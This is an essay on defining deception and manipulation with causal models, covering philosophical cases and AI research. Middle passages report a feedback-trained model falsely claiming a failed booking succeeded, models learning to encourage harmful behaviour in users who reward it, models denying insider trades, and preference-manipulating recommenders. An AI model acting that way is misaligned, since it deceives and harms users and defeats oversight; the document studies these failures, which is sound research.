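In the army game, as before, the army is strong nine times in ten. It gets 2 for avoiding an attack and another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. It knows its own strength, but the opponent sees only whether it defends or retreats. The opponent gets 1 for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, the army always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat.

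| Army's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Retreat when weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Retreat when weak, if the opponent were never going to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

To check for intention, we compare bluffing with the honest policy of retreating when weak. Bluffing averages 2.9 and honesty averages 2.8, but honesty would do better than bluffing, averaging 3.0, if the opponent were never going to attack. The weak army therefore intentionally causes the opponent to hold back. A strong army defends under both policies, so compared with honesty, it doesn't intentionally cause the opponent to hold back.

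When the army is weak, the opponent also has a false belief. By the behavioural test, it believes that the army is strong, because it holds back as it would if it had observed a strong army, and it would have attacked if it had observed a weak one.

The army doesn't share the belief that it is strong, since it can see that it is weak. The behavioural test gives the same result. The army defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength, and it doesn't count as believing either that it is strong or that it is weak. The third condition therefore covers influencers who act without regard to the truth as well as those who know they are misleading someone.

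All three conditions hold, so the weak army deceives its opponent.

### Reading beliefs off behaviour

The behavioural test has an advantage for AI because we can apply it without looking inside a system. But under this test, someone who has made no error can count as having a false belief. After seeing the army defend, the opponent should think there is a 90% chance that it is strong. Acting as if the army is strong is then a good bet, but it loses one time in ten. Whether the opponent has a false belief in those cases depends on how confident someone must be to believe something, and the definition doesn't include degrees of confidence.

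The test can also miss beliefs. Suppose Tonya's sister is in hospital across the water, so Tonya will take the ferry whatever the risk. Irving tells her the ferry is dangerous. She believes him and spends the whole crossing terrified. Since she would have sailed either way, the test finds no belief about the danger.

Other models represent beliefs separately from choices. In Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), each agent's beliefs are explicit probabilities that it updates as it watches the other. Some agents can reason only about what the other wants, while others can also reason about what the other believes about them. The simpler agents can't work out what the more sophisticated ones are doing, but they can notice behaviour that doesn't fit their expectations and protect themselves, for example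 by quitting the game. A model like this can include a target who knows that something is wrong but not what. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) brings beliefs about beliefs into graphical models of games.

### Testing language models for intentions

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when researchers fix that outcome. This gives the same results as their original definition if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and switches policy only when it gains from switching.

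Ward and colleagues applied the test to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

In another test, researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana and continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. Under the definition, "monkey" is therefore an intended means.

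The test gave a stranger result when a user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to prioritise avoiding harm over being helpful. Either is possible because an intervention written into a prompt can change much more than the outcome it is supposed to fix.

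*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and then denies having done so. This looks deceptive, but the system doesn't choose the denial for its effect on anyone.

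Language models also choose words partly at random, so a model that strongly favours the truth will sometimes produce a falsehood. Shkolnikov recommends looking at the scores a model gives to possible answers before it selects one. If it favours a false answer, we still have to check whether it does so because misleading the user benefits the model. A model that denies trades it made, but doesn't admit to trades it never made, favours falsehoods only when they protect its gains. In experiments with two families of models, he found that behaviour that looks deceptive can arise without such a mechanism. He also found direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving them.

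A further question is where the aim came from. GPT-4 tried to elicit "banana" because the researchers told it to, and Shkolnikov compares a model in this position to a person reading from a misleading script. His definition of deceit allows someone else to supply the objective. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) locates intent in a system's design, and counts an outcome as intentional if the system has its architecture in order to cause that outcome.

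Some researchers define deception without requiring the system to have intentions. Shkolnikov discusses Park and colleagues' definition of AI deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, bases its definition on theories of animal signalling. Such definitions help in assessing risks, because a false belief can do the same damage whatever produced it. They are less useful for distinguishing manipulation from honest mistakes.

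It is also unclear how much counterfactual methods will help in practice. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), a review of work combining causality with game theory, leaves out advances on counterfactuals in games because their practical usefulness is "under scrutiny".

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* takes a broader approach and describes four features that a definition of AI manipulation might include:

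- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way increases the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as though it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- **Covertness:** people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off.

Each feature has problems. A system can have an incentive and never learn to act on it, while an untrained system might do something manipulative by chance. A definition that leaves out intent would count a system as manipulative if it tried a harmful tactic once while exploring its options. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also treats intent as useful for separating accidents from a systematic pattern. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent or how much of it to require.

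*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* regards covertness as a likely requirement for manipulation. If people know about an influence and accept it, they are open to persuasion, and if they know about it but don't accept it, the influence is coercion. This division leaves little room for a child's nagging, which parents notice and don't welcome but can still refuse. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good indicator of manipulation, but one that is sometimes counterproductive. More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward a hidden objective.

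Whether a system harms its users depends on the baseline we compare them with. If the baseline is how they were before using the system, even learning something from the news might count as harm. We could instead use how they would have changed without the system, but then we would have to decide whether "without" means, for example, seeing posts in order of date, using a competitor's product or staying offline.

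Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it causes harm, as some researchers have proposed, would be too broad. It would include a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, even though such a system has to influence students' beliefs to be useful.

The four features describe what a system does and what happens to its user, but they don't capture that a guilt trip produces too much guilt. The definition of deception does include a standard for the target's mental state, because it requires the target's belief to be false.

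### Replacing the false belief

We can try to define manipulation on the same plan as deception. This definition is our own construction, and none of these works proposes it. An influencer manipulates a target if:

1. the influencer intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target makes that decision with a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the influencer's own ideal for it.

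The definition uses Noggle's ideals, such as truth for beliefs and fittingness for emotions. It doesn't need a separate condition about what the influencer believes, because it already measures the target's state of mind against the influencer's standard. However, it needs more variables than the definition of deception. We can ask whether Tonya acts as though she had observed danger, but no observation could replace guilt this way, so the model has to include guilt as a variable.

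Five cases test whether the formal definitions can be extended to manipulation. The first, a lie about the ferry, is easy. The second is a true but misleading statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes. The other three are nagging, the guilt trip about Irving's dinner party, and the program that sends householders a frightening photograph because doing so sells more burglar alarms.

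| Case | Does the target's state of mind fall short of the influencer's own ideal? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irving says the ferry is dangerous, knowing that it is safe | yes, he knows that her belief is false | manipulation |
| A speaker mentions real crashes to keep someone off a plane | yes, if the speaker thinks flying is safer than the listener now does | manipulation |
| A teenager nags a parent into buying a phone | only if the parent gives in against their own judgment | depends on the parent |
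| Irving gives Tonya 7 points of guilt about a dinner party and thinks 2 would be fitting | yes | manipulation |
| A program sends the photograph that sells the most alarms | the program has no ideal | not manipulation |

In every case, the influencer intentionally causes the decision. This is true even of the program, because the accurate figures would work just as well if the same householders were going to buy anyway.

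The definition improves on the definition of deception by covering guilt trips and true stories that frighten people without giving them a false belief. But it excludes the program, which the definition of deception can include. Suppose the photograph makes householders falsely believe that break-ins are common in their town. The program intentionally causes them to buy and doesn't itself believe that break-ins are common, so it deceives them. The new definition misses this case because it replaces falsehood, which doesn't depend on the influencer, with the influencer's own ideal.

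### Which failures can we repair?

The new definition also counts some innocent influence as manipulation. Suppose Irving truthfully warns Tonya about a dangerous crossing. He thinks 6 points of fear would be fitting, but she is an anxious person and feels 9. She stays home if her fear reaches 5. He intentionally causes her to stay, and her fear is greater than he thinks it should be, so the definition counts his warning as manipulation.

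We can solve this problem with a structural causal model. If we set her fear to the fitting level of 6, she still stays, so the excess fear made no difference. She leaves if we set her guilt about the dinner party to its fitting level of 2, so the excess guilt kept her at home.

Another problem is that the definition of deception itself doesn't require the influencer to cause the false belief. Suppose Tonya already believes, wrongly, that the ferry is dangerous. She would have taken it anyway, but Irving invites her to dinner and she decides the trip isn't worth the risk. If she had known the ferry was safe, she would have turned him down. He intentionally caused her decision, she has a false belief, and he doesn't share it. The definition therefore counts his invitation as deception, although at worst he took advantage of a mistake she had already made. To exclude this case, we can check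 whether her belief would have been any closer to the truth without him.

To bring the program back in, we can follow the definition of deception more closely and separate the correct ideal from the influencer's view of it. In the revised definition, an influencer manipulates a target if:

1. the influencer intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the influence moves one of the target's beliefs, desires or emotions further from the correct ideal;
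3. the target would have decided differently if that state had met the ideal;
4. the influencer does not believe that it meets the ideal.

The program now manipulates householders if the photograph frightens them more than their risk warrants and they wouldn't have bought an alarm had their fear been fitting. It meets the last condition, that it doesn't believe their fear is fitting, because it has no belief about how frightened they should be. This condition also covers people who are merely reckless, which suits Baron's view that manipulators need not aim to mislead anyone.

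This approach again requires the correct ideal, which the causal facts don't supply. Using the influencer's own ideal avoided this problem only for influencers who had one. We could use the ideal of the program's designers, much as *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI system's intention can be inferred from its designers' intentions. But designers who never thought about fear have no ideal for us to use. The same article also mentions foreseeable harm, as in negligence law, which would require a standard for what designers ought to foresee.

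The definition still fails in some cases, whichever ideal we use. A parent who sensibly buys the phone for some peace and quiet, or a friend who gives in to a threat to end the friendship, may have no faulty belief, desire or emotion. The definition can't count these cases as manipulation unless we add a baseline for how people should treat each other. And if the photograph happens to produce exactly the right amount of fear, the program isn't manipulative under the revised definition, though on Klenk's account its indifference would still make it so. We could add his test as an alternative condition, but the definition would then be disjunctive and have the same weakness as Rudinow's.

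### When the plan works by another route

People sometimes get the result they intended in a way they didn't intend, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain. In an example Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from Donald Davidson, a climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. His wish to be safe caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally.

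In Davidson's example, a climber wants to drop the man he is holding on a rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say he didn't drop the man intentionally, because an agent intends an action only if it has an alternative, and the climber had none when he let go. The same condition explains why some cases of influence aren't manipulation. Suppose Irving plans to guilt-trip Tonya into staying, but he is so ashamed of the idea that he starts to cry, and she stays to comfort him. His plan caused her to stay, but he couldn't help crying, so he hasn't manipulated her.

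In another case, from Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues handle this by using the man's own model of the world, in which the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he intended neither to hit the pedestrian nor to kill his uncle in this way.

Neither answer helps if Irving acts deliberately and gets what he wants in a way he didn't intend. Suppose he lies about the ferry to frighten Tonya. She sees through the lie, becomes far angrier than she should, and stays at home to confront him. He chose to lie in order to keep her at home, and she stayed because of an excessive emotion that he caused and doesn't think is fitting. Under the revised definition, he has manipulated her. It seems more accurate to say that he tried to manipulate her, failed,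 and got what he wanted by luck.

We could require the influencer to intend the emotion through which the influence works. Irving's model of the situation doesn't include Tonya's anger, so he didn't intend it. But the program's model may have variables only for messages and sales, not for fear, in which case this requirement would exclude the program again.

A better repair is to ask why the influencer chose this act. Irving would still have lied if he had known that Tonya wouldn't get angry, but he would have tried something else if he had known that she wouldn't be frightened. The program chose the photograph because it sold more alarms in trials. If the photograph hadn't frightened the householders in those trials, it would have sold fewer, and the program would have sent the figures. The householders' fear therefore helps explain the program's choice, but Tonya's anger doesn't help explain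 Irving's. A structural causal model can represent this difference if it includes Irving's expectations and the program's trials.

### Choosing the variables

This repair works only if the model distinguishes fear from anger. If the model had a single variable for how upset Tonya is, Irving would have planned to upset her and succeeded, so he would count as a manipulator under the definition.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether someone intends an outcome can depend on how the model divides events into variables. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man and whether he dies, the person who pulls the lever intends the trolley to hit him, because that is what stops it, but doesn't intend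 his death. If one variable covers both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the person can't imagine the man surviving.

The same problem would arise if we required manipulators to intend the shortfall itself. Irving wants Tonya to feel 7 points of guilt about his dinner party, which is 5 too many. If the model has one variable for her guilt, he intends an amount that is in fact excessive. If the modeller adds a variable for the excess, with an arrow into it from guilt and none out of it, the excess is only a side effect, even though the situation being modelled is the same.

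For a human influencer, we can try to choose variables that match the way the person thinks. Irving may never have separated the guilt he wanted Tonya to feel from the guilt she ought to feel, or he may have known that he wanted her to feel too much. Choosing such variables is harder for an AI system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a system may not divide the world as people do, and may draw no boundary between a user's beliefs, the user's preferences and the system itself. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if that is the result. Translating its concepts into human ones might take too much computing power or be impossible.

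## Is influence legitimate if the target would endorse it on reflection?

To apply the last definition to Irving or a program, we had to know how much fear or guilt was correct, and we couldn't determine that from the causal facts. We could instead let the target decide. On a reflective-endorsement account, an influence is legitimate if the target would accept it knowing how it worked.

This idea grew out of Harry Frankfurt's and Gerald Dworkin's theories of autonomy. Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, so if he takes it, he acts on a desire he would rather not have. Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept or change them. We can also ask whether a person accepts an outside influence, such as the way Irving got Tonya to stay at home.

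Accepting an influence in this sense means approving of it, not giving in to it. Tonya gives in when Irving threatens to end their friendship, but she presumably wishes he hadn't made the threat. The account can cover both trickery and pressure, since people usually object to both.

### Seduction and education

Education and seduction both change what people want, often without much argument. A teacher who has her class sing every morning may give the children a love of music that no argument could have produced. Most of them would probably approve if they knew what she was doing. People who flirt usually know that each is trying to charm the other, and enjoy it.

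*Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* opens with an example from *The Game*, Neil Strauss's book about pickup artists. Ross Jeffries asks an uninterested waitress questions that make her recall feelings of attraction. He links those feelings to gestures and touches, which he can then repeat to bring the feelings back. Flirting also works on people's feelings, so a theory on which all non-rational influence is objectionable would rule out both flirting and Jeffries's technique. An endorsement account can distinguish them, because the waitress would probably object if she knew what the gestures were for.

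It could also explain the claim in *Sexual liberalism and seduction* that some seduction is presumptively immoral even without force, fraud or taking advantage of someone's desperate circumstances. The paper's argument appeals partly to autonomy.

The account has trouble with people who object to legitimate influence. Someone who hates being proved wrong might not endorse being persuaded even by a sound argument, but that doesn't make the argument manipulative. A defender of the account could reply that this person would endorse it if she reflected calmly and fairly. The account would then need a standard for good reflection, which this person might not meet.

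### Can people welcome manipulation?

In a 2005 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation discusses, Sarah Buss argues that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has little to do with autonomy. The first part of her argument is that manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. If Irving lies about the ferry, Tonya still decides for herself whether to sail.

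Buss also argues that an autonomous person would not always reject manipulation. She calls manipulation and deception "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by behaving in ways that we could reasonably call manipulative.

One reply to the first part is that autonomy includes the ability to achieve one's chosen ends. Irving's lie may leave Tonya's values and ability to reason intact, but it makes her less able to achieve her goal of crossing when it is safe. Pressure might also reduce her autonomy without amounting to coercion.

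A defender can reply to the second objection that the manipulation people welcome in courtship isn't wrongful. Endorsement could still be a test of whether manipulation is wrong, but not of whether influence is manipulation, because the reply accepts that lovers can knowingly welcome being manipulated.

People can also approve of courtship in general but object to a particular tactic. A man may be glad that his date dressed up and laughed at his weaker jokes, but not that she pretended to share his religion. The test therefore has to specify which influence he is judging and how specifically it is described. Courtship may be a poor guide to other settings. Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central to small-scale personal relationships, though it still places important limits on them.

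### Keeping Tonya from going back

In another case from the encyclopedia entry, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Suppose he makes her feel far guiltier than she should about the worry she would cause her friends. Later she learns what he did and is grateful.

Irving's influence passes the endorsement test, and he was probably right to use it. Yet it seems he should have helped her honestly if he could have. This suggests his manipulation was wrong to some extent, even though the benefit outweighed the wrong.

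Someone who explains the wrongness of manipulation by its effect on autonomy has several possible replies:

- Irving did nothing wrong, even to a small extent, because he helped Tonya carry out her own decision.
- He undermined her autonomy briefly, which counts against what he did, but protected it overall, which justifies it. People who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even for the sake of that same person's autonomy will not accept this.
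- He imposed an end on her. This is Renzo's view of paternalistic manipulation. Irving makes Tonya's goal his own, but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

Renzo's reply seems right if Irving acted without asking. But if Tonya had told him beforehand, "If I start to go back, do whatever it takes to stop me," it would be harder to say that he imposed anything on her. What she would accept is different from what she has authorised, just as a patient who would have agreed to an operation has not necessarily agreed to it. A causal model can include a variable for whether she gave permission, but a test of what she would endorse does not use that variable.

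### When the influence produces the approval

Tonya's gratitude is convincing partly because she had decided to leave before Irving did anything. In other cases, the influence itself produces the target's approval.

Suppose a company runs a three-week retreat that uses long days, little sleep, group chanting and constant praise to make guests devoted to its founder. The share of guests who approve of being influenced like this rises from 30% before the retreat to 90% afterwards. If nothing else changed their minds, at least 60% of the guests approve only because they went.

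Let M be 1 if a person goes on the retreat and 0 if she doesn't, V what she values, and A whether she approves of the influence. The graph contains the path M → V → A, so the retreat affects the approval we would use to judge it. Guests asked afterwards would strongly approve of the retreat, and they might approve even more if it had changed them more thoroughly. We could require that nobody has manipulated the guests' reflection, but a definition of manipulation that included this requirement would be circular.

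We can't ignore approval just because the influence produced it. Suppose a school makes teenagers take music lessons, and again 30% approve beforehand and 90% afterwards. The path and the size of the effect are the same as for the retreat. But most people would take the students' later approval seriously, since learning to enjoy music may have put them in a better position to judge the lessons.

### Which self should judge?

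An endorsement account therefore has to specify whose approval counts. Let K be 1 if someone has explained to the person how the influence works and 0 otherwise. Let A(m, k) indicate whether she would approve if M were m and K were k. The first two rows below repeat the figures above, assuming that everyone hears an explanation before the second survey. The last row adds invented figures for people who hear the explanation but stay at home or take no lessons.

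| Whose approval counts | What we calculate | Retreat | Music lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | A before the influence begins | 30% | 30% |
| The later self | A(1, 1) | 90% | 90% |
| A self who is informed but not influenced | A(0, 1) | 10% | 60% |

Most earlier selves reject both the retreat and the lessons, while most later selves accept both. Only the informed but uninfluenced selves distinguish between the two, so their approval is the most promising version of the test. We could estimate it by randomly choosing some applicants to stay home, explaining the retreat's methods to them and asking whether they approve.

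However, the explanation can also change people. Suppose one group hears about the methods from former guests and 10% approve, while another hears an equally accurate account from current guests, whose enthusiasm is infectious, and 45% approve. A(0, 1) has no single value until we choose an explanation, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing how a surgeon states the odds.

A structural causal model might fix this problem. K can affect approval directly, because people learn what they are judging, and through V, because what they care about changes. We could keep only the direct effect by setting K to 1 and holding V at the value it would have had with no influence and no explanation. This is another path-specific effect, so experiments can't reveal it without further assumptions.

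Sometimes a person may be unable to become fully informed and keep her old values. A teenager can learn what happens in a music lesson without coming to care about music. But if she can't fully understand what it is like to love music until she loves it, then no fully informed version of her has her old values. The model's equations might still give an answer for a fully informed teenager with those values, but she could never be that person.

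The uninfluenced self can also be hard to identify when an influence is widespread. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems change people's preferences, notes that users' preferences develop together through shared environments and social feedback. A person who has never used a popular system may still have been influenced by it through friends who use it.

The test works best for brief influences that don't change a person's values. A patient who learns that her surgeon chose to quote the survival rate to sway her can judge the tactic by much the same values as before. The test works worst for influences that change people deeply, which are the cases where we most want to know whether their approval can be trusted.

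### Rewarding a system for approval

Designers who reward an AI system for pleasing its users also have to choose which version of the user it should please. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose evaluations can change and ask which of those evaluations a system should try to satisfy.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. He returns to his original state if the system leaves him alone. The two simplest policies score as follows over three steps.

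| Who evaluates each step | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | 30 |

A system rewarded for Bob's approval at each of three steps will convert him, because two steps of enthusiasm outweigh one of dislike. Over only two steps, converting him scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20, so planning further ahead strengthens the incentive to convert him. If only his final opinion counts, converting him scores higher than doing nothing even with just one step.

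Using Bob's starting values protects him here, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. A person can also approve of something they will later hate. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that makes him miserable and keeps him there. Using the values he would have had without the system gives the same result.

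Carroll and colleagues also consider an idealised self, who might be fully informed, calm and impartial. They doubt that anyone could reach such a state or that designers could work out what a person in it would want.

Choosing a better rule may not be enough, as a comparison with a personal trainer shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same structure and numbers as Bob's. If the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone, no rule that uses only the structure and numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

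One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, for example that conspiracy theories are often false. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete but doubt that designers could include everything that matters. Adding that the theories are often false would help with Bob's case, but the influence would then be judged by whether the theories are true rather than by whether Bob approves of it.

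They also propose a rule that avoids choosing which version of a person to defer to. A system may influence someone only if every version of that person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of inaction. This rule protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer from nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. *Constructive Alignment* reaches the related conclusion that designers who model changing preferences still need norms about which changes count as improvements.

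In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model by rewarding it for positive feedback from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The users approved because they didn't know it had failed, and they would probably have given different feedback if they had known.

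Another test by Williams and colleagues comes closer to a case where the influence itself produces the approval. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and could then rate the model more highly, so the model learned to play down the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic. But in a test with simulated therapy clients, they found that a model could learn to encourage harmful behaviour only in clients who would reward it, even when these clients made up just 2% of the total. A high average approval rating can therefore hide such behaviour, though the experiment can't show how many real users are like these clients.

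Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in 0.076% of them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Some users may like to defer to the assistant or hear it agree with them, so this doesn't prove that the assistant caused their approval.

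Some users sent messages that the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues treat such regret as a sign of actual distortion, but they warn that distortion can also occur without regret. They found cases of distorted beliefs and actions but none of distorted value judgements. Distorted value judgements may be rare, but people whose values had changed might also see nothing to regret.

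## Can a preference's causal history show that it was manipulated?

If a person's present approval can't show whether anyone manipulated her, perhaps her past can.

The philosopher Alfred Mele gave the best-known example in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to produce more. When persuasion fails, he has psychologists identify the values that motivate Ann, and brainwashers then give Beth the same values and erase any competing ones.

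Beth now works as hard as Ann and endorses her new values when she reflects on them. If autonomy depended only on a person's present state of mind, the two women would be equally autonomous. Mele thinks they are not, because Ann developed her values herself. Theories on which autonomy also depends on how a person acquired her values are called historical.

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses a pair of cases from Mele's later work. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he had doubts about his cruelty and freely set out to get rid of them. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists gave her Chuck's values while she slept. Each then kills someone. Many people will judge that Chuck is morally responsible and that Sally is not, although the two now have similar values and may reason equally well.

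Philosophers mostly use these cases of global manipulation to ask whether someone is autonomous or responsible, which is a different question from whether anyone manipulated her. For example, a cashier who hands over money at gunpoint isn't to blame, but few people would say the robber manipulated him.

### What the present can't reveal

Let H be a person's history, V her present values and Y what she chooses. If history affects choice only through present values, the graph is H → V → Y. As long as nothing else connects H with Y, it follows that

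Pr(Y = y | V = v, H = h) = Pr(Y = y | V = v).

Once we know her values, her history tells us nothing more about what she will choose.

Suppose a university has 100 philosophers. The dean has brainwashed 20 of them, who all now put philosophy first. Of the other 80, 20 put philosophy first and 60 don't. People who put philosophy first work on a given Sunday with probability 0.9, and the rest with probability 0.2. The chance that someone works on Sunday is therefore 0.9 for those the dean brainwashed and 0.375 for everyone else, so history predicts behaviour. But among the 40 who put philosophy first, the chance is 0.9 whether or not the dean brainwashed them.

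Experiments on their present choices don't help either. If the same function turns Ann's and Beth's values and circumstances into choices, they will respond in the same way when we offer them concert tickets, cut their pay or argue that they are wasting their lives. Two people can therefore behave alike in every such test and still differ in autonomy, if a historical theory is right.

In practice, history can affect choice by routes other than V. Sally keeps her memories, and her desire to kill surprises her. Beth might read her old diaries and start to wonder. The dean might check the offices of the people he has brainwashed, giving them an extra reason to come in on Sundays. But memories and office checks are also facts about the present. If we add them to the model and hold them fixed along with V, knowing the history again doesn't help us predict choice.

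A structural causal model that includes the past can distinguish the two women. If we remove the brainwashers from the model, Beth goes home earlier and Ann carries on as before. The model also represents the brainwashing rather well. Beth's values used to depend on her earlier values and her reflection. The brainwashers overrode that dependence and set her values directly, which is what an intervention does in a causal model.

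### Which pasts are objectionable?

Ann's values have causes too. Perhaps her parents praised her for reading, or a teacher lent her a book that influenced her. A graph with an arrow from history to values describes both Ann and Beth, so we need a rule for deciding which histories undermine autonomy.

In 1991 John Christman proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she did not resist the process that produced it when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Beth would surely have resisted the brainwashers, so the condition correctly implies that she is not autonomous with respect to the desires they gave her. A structural causal model can represent the condition with one variable for whether she attends to the process and another for whether she resists.

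The condition is harder to apply to people whose upbringing taught them never to resist. A girl raised to obey her parents might not object when they choose her religion, career and husband. Christman therefore also requires that nothing inhibited her self-reflection and that this reflection was minimally rational. A model can include her obedience, but someone has to decide whether it inhibits reflection or is just trust. Resistance may not show manipulation either, since small children resist learning to share and their later generosity doesn't seem any less their own.

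Mele looks instead at whether the process bypassed the person's capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess her values critically. Theories of this kind concern how a person acquired her values, whereas the bypassing theories discussed earlier concern how an influence reached a particular choice. Beth and Sally had these capacities, and the people who changed their values bypassed those capacities. But very young children have hardly any such capacities to bypass, so the idea does not easily separate a good upbringing from a bad one.

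Bypassing also comes in degrees. De Marco and Cyr describe a case of Mele's in which Carl has given up snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him an urge to eat one. He can always resist, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating those snacks depends on whether his urges came from the messages or arose normally.

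Perhaps indoctrination differs from upbringing in how it affects a person's later ability to change her mind. Two eighteen-year-olds might both hold their parents' political views with a strength of 8 out of 10, but when they hear strong evidence against those views, one drops to 4 and the other stays at 8. If V is the strength of the view and E is 1 when they hear the evidence and 0 otherwise, the first follows V = 8 − 4E and the second follows V = 8. A structural causal model can easily represent this difference, but it is in how they respond now, so we wouldn't need to know their histories to find it.

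Resistance to argument also isn't enough to identify indoctrination. Before the psychologists changed her, Sally's character ruled out any desire to seriously hurt someone. Probably no argument for cruelty would have moved her, yet nobody would conclude that her parents had indoctrinated her. To use this test, we would have to say which values ought to stay open to revision, and the equations don't contain that information.

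### A person with no past

Some philosophers doubt that history matters at all, and they argue this using imaginary people who come into existence fully formed. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and creates Cora, who is exactly like Ann, including in her values and her ability to reason. If autonomy required a person to have developed her values over time, Cora would not be autonomous on her first day, which many people find hard to believe.

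A historical theory can avoid this result by requiring only that an agent not have a bad history. Nobody bypassed Cora's capacities, because she had none until the lightning struck. Beth had capacities and values of her own, and the brainwashers overrode them. In a causal model, Cora has no earlier values that an intervention could disconnect from her present ones.

The critic can reply that Beth and Cora both received Ann's values in an instant, from outside, and are now equally able to question them. Perhaps the dean terribly wronged the earlier Beth without making the present one less autonomous. The model contains every fact the two sides agree on, including what the brainwashers erased, but it doesn't settle whether Beth's loss still affects her autonomy.

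### Plum's four histories

If everything has a cause, ordinary histories may threaten freedom as much as manipulation does. Derk Pereboom argues for this with four versions of a story in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, summarises them:

| Case | What makes Plum decide to kill White |
|---|---|
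| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time |
| 3 | His home and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way |
| 4 | He is an ordinary selfish person in a deterministic world |

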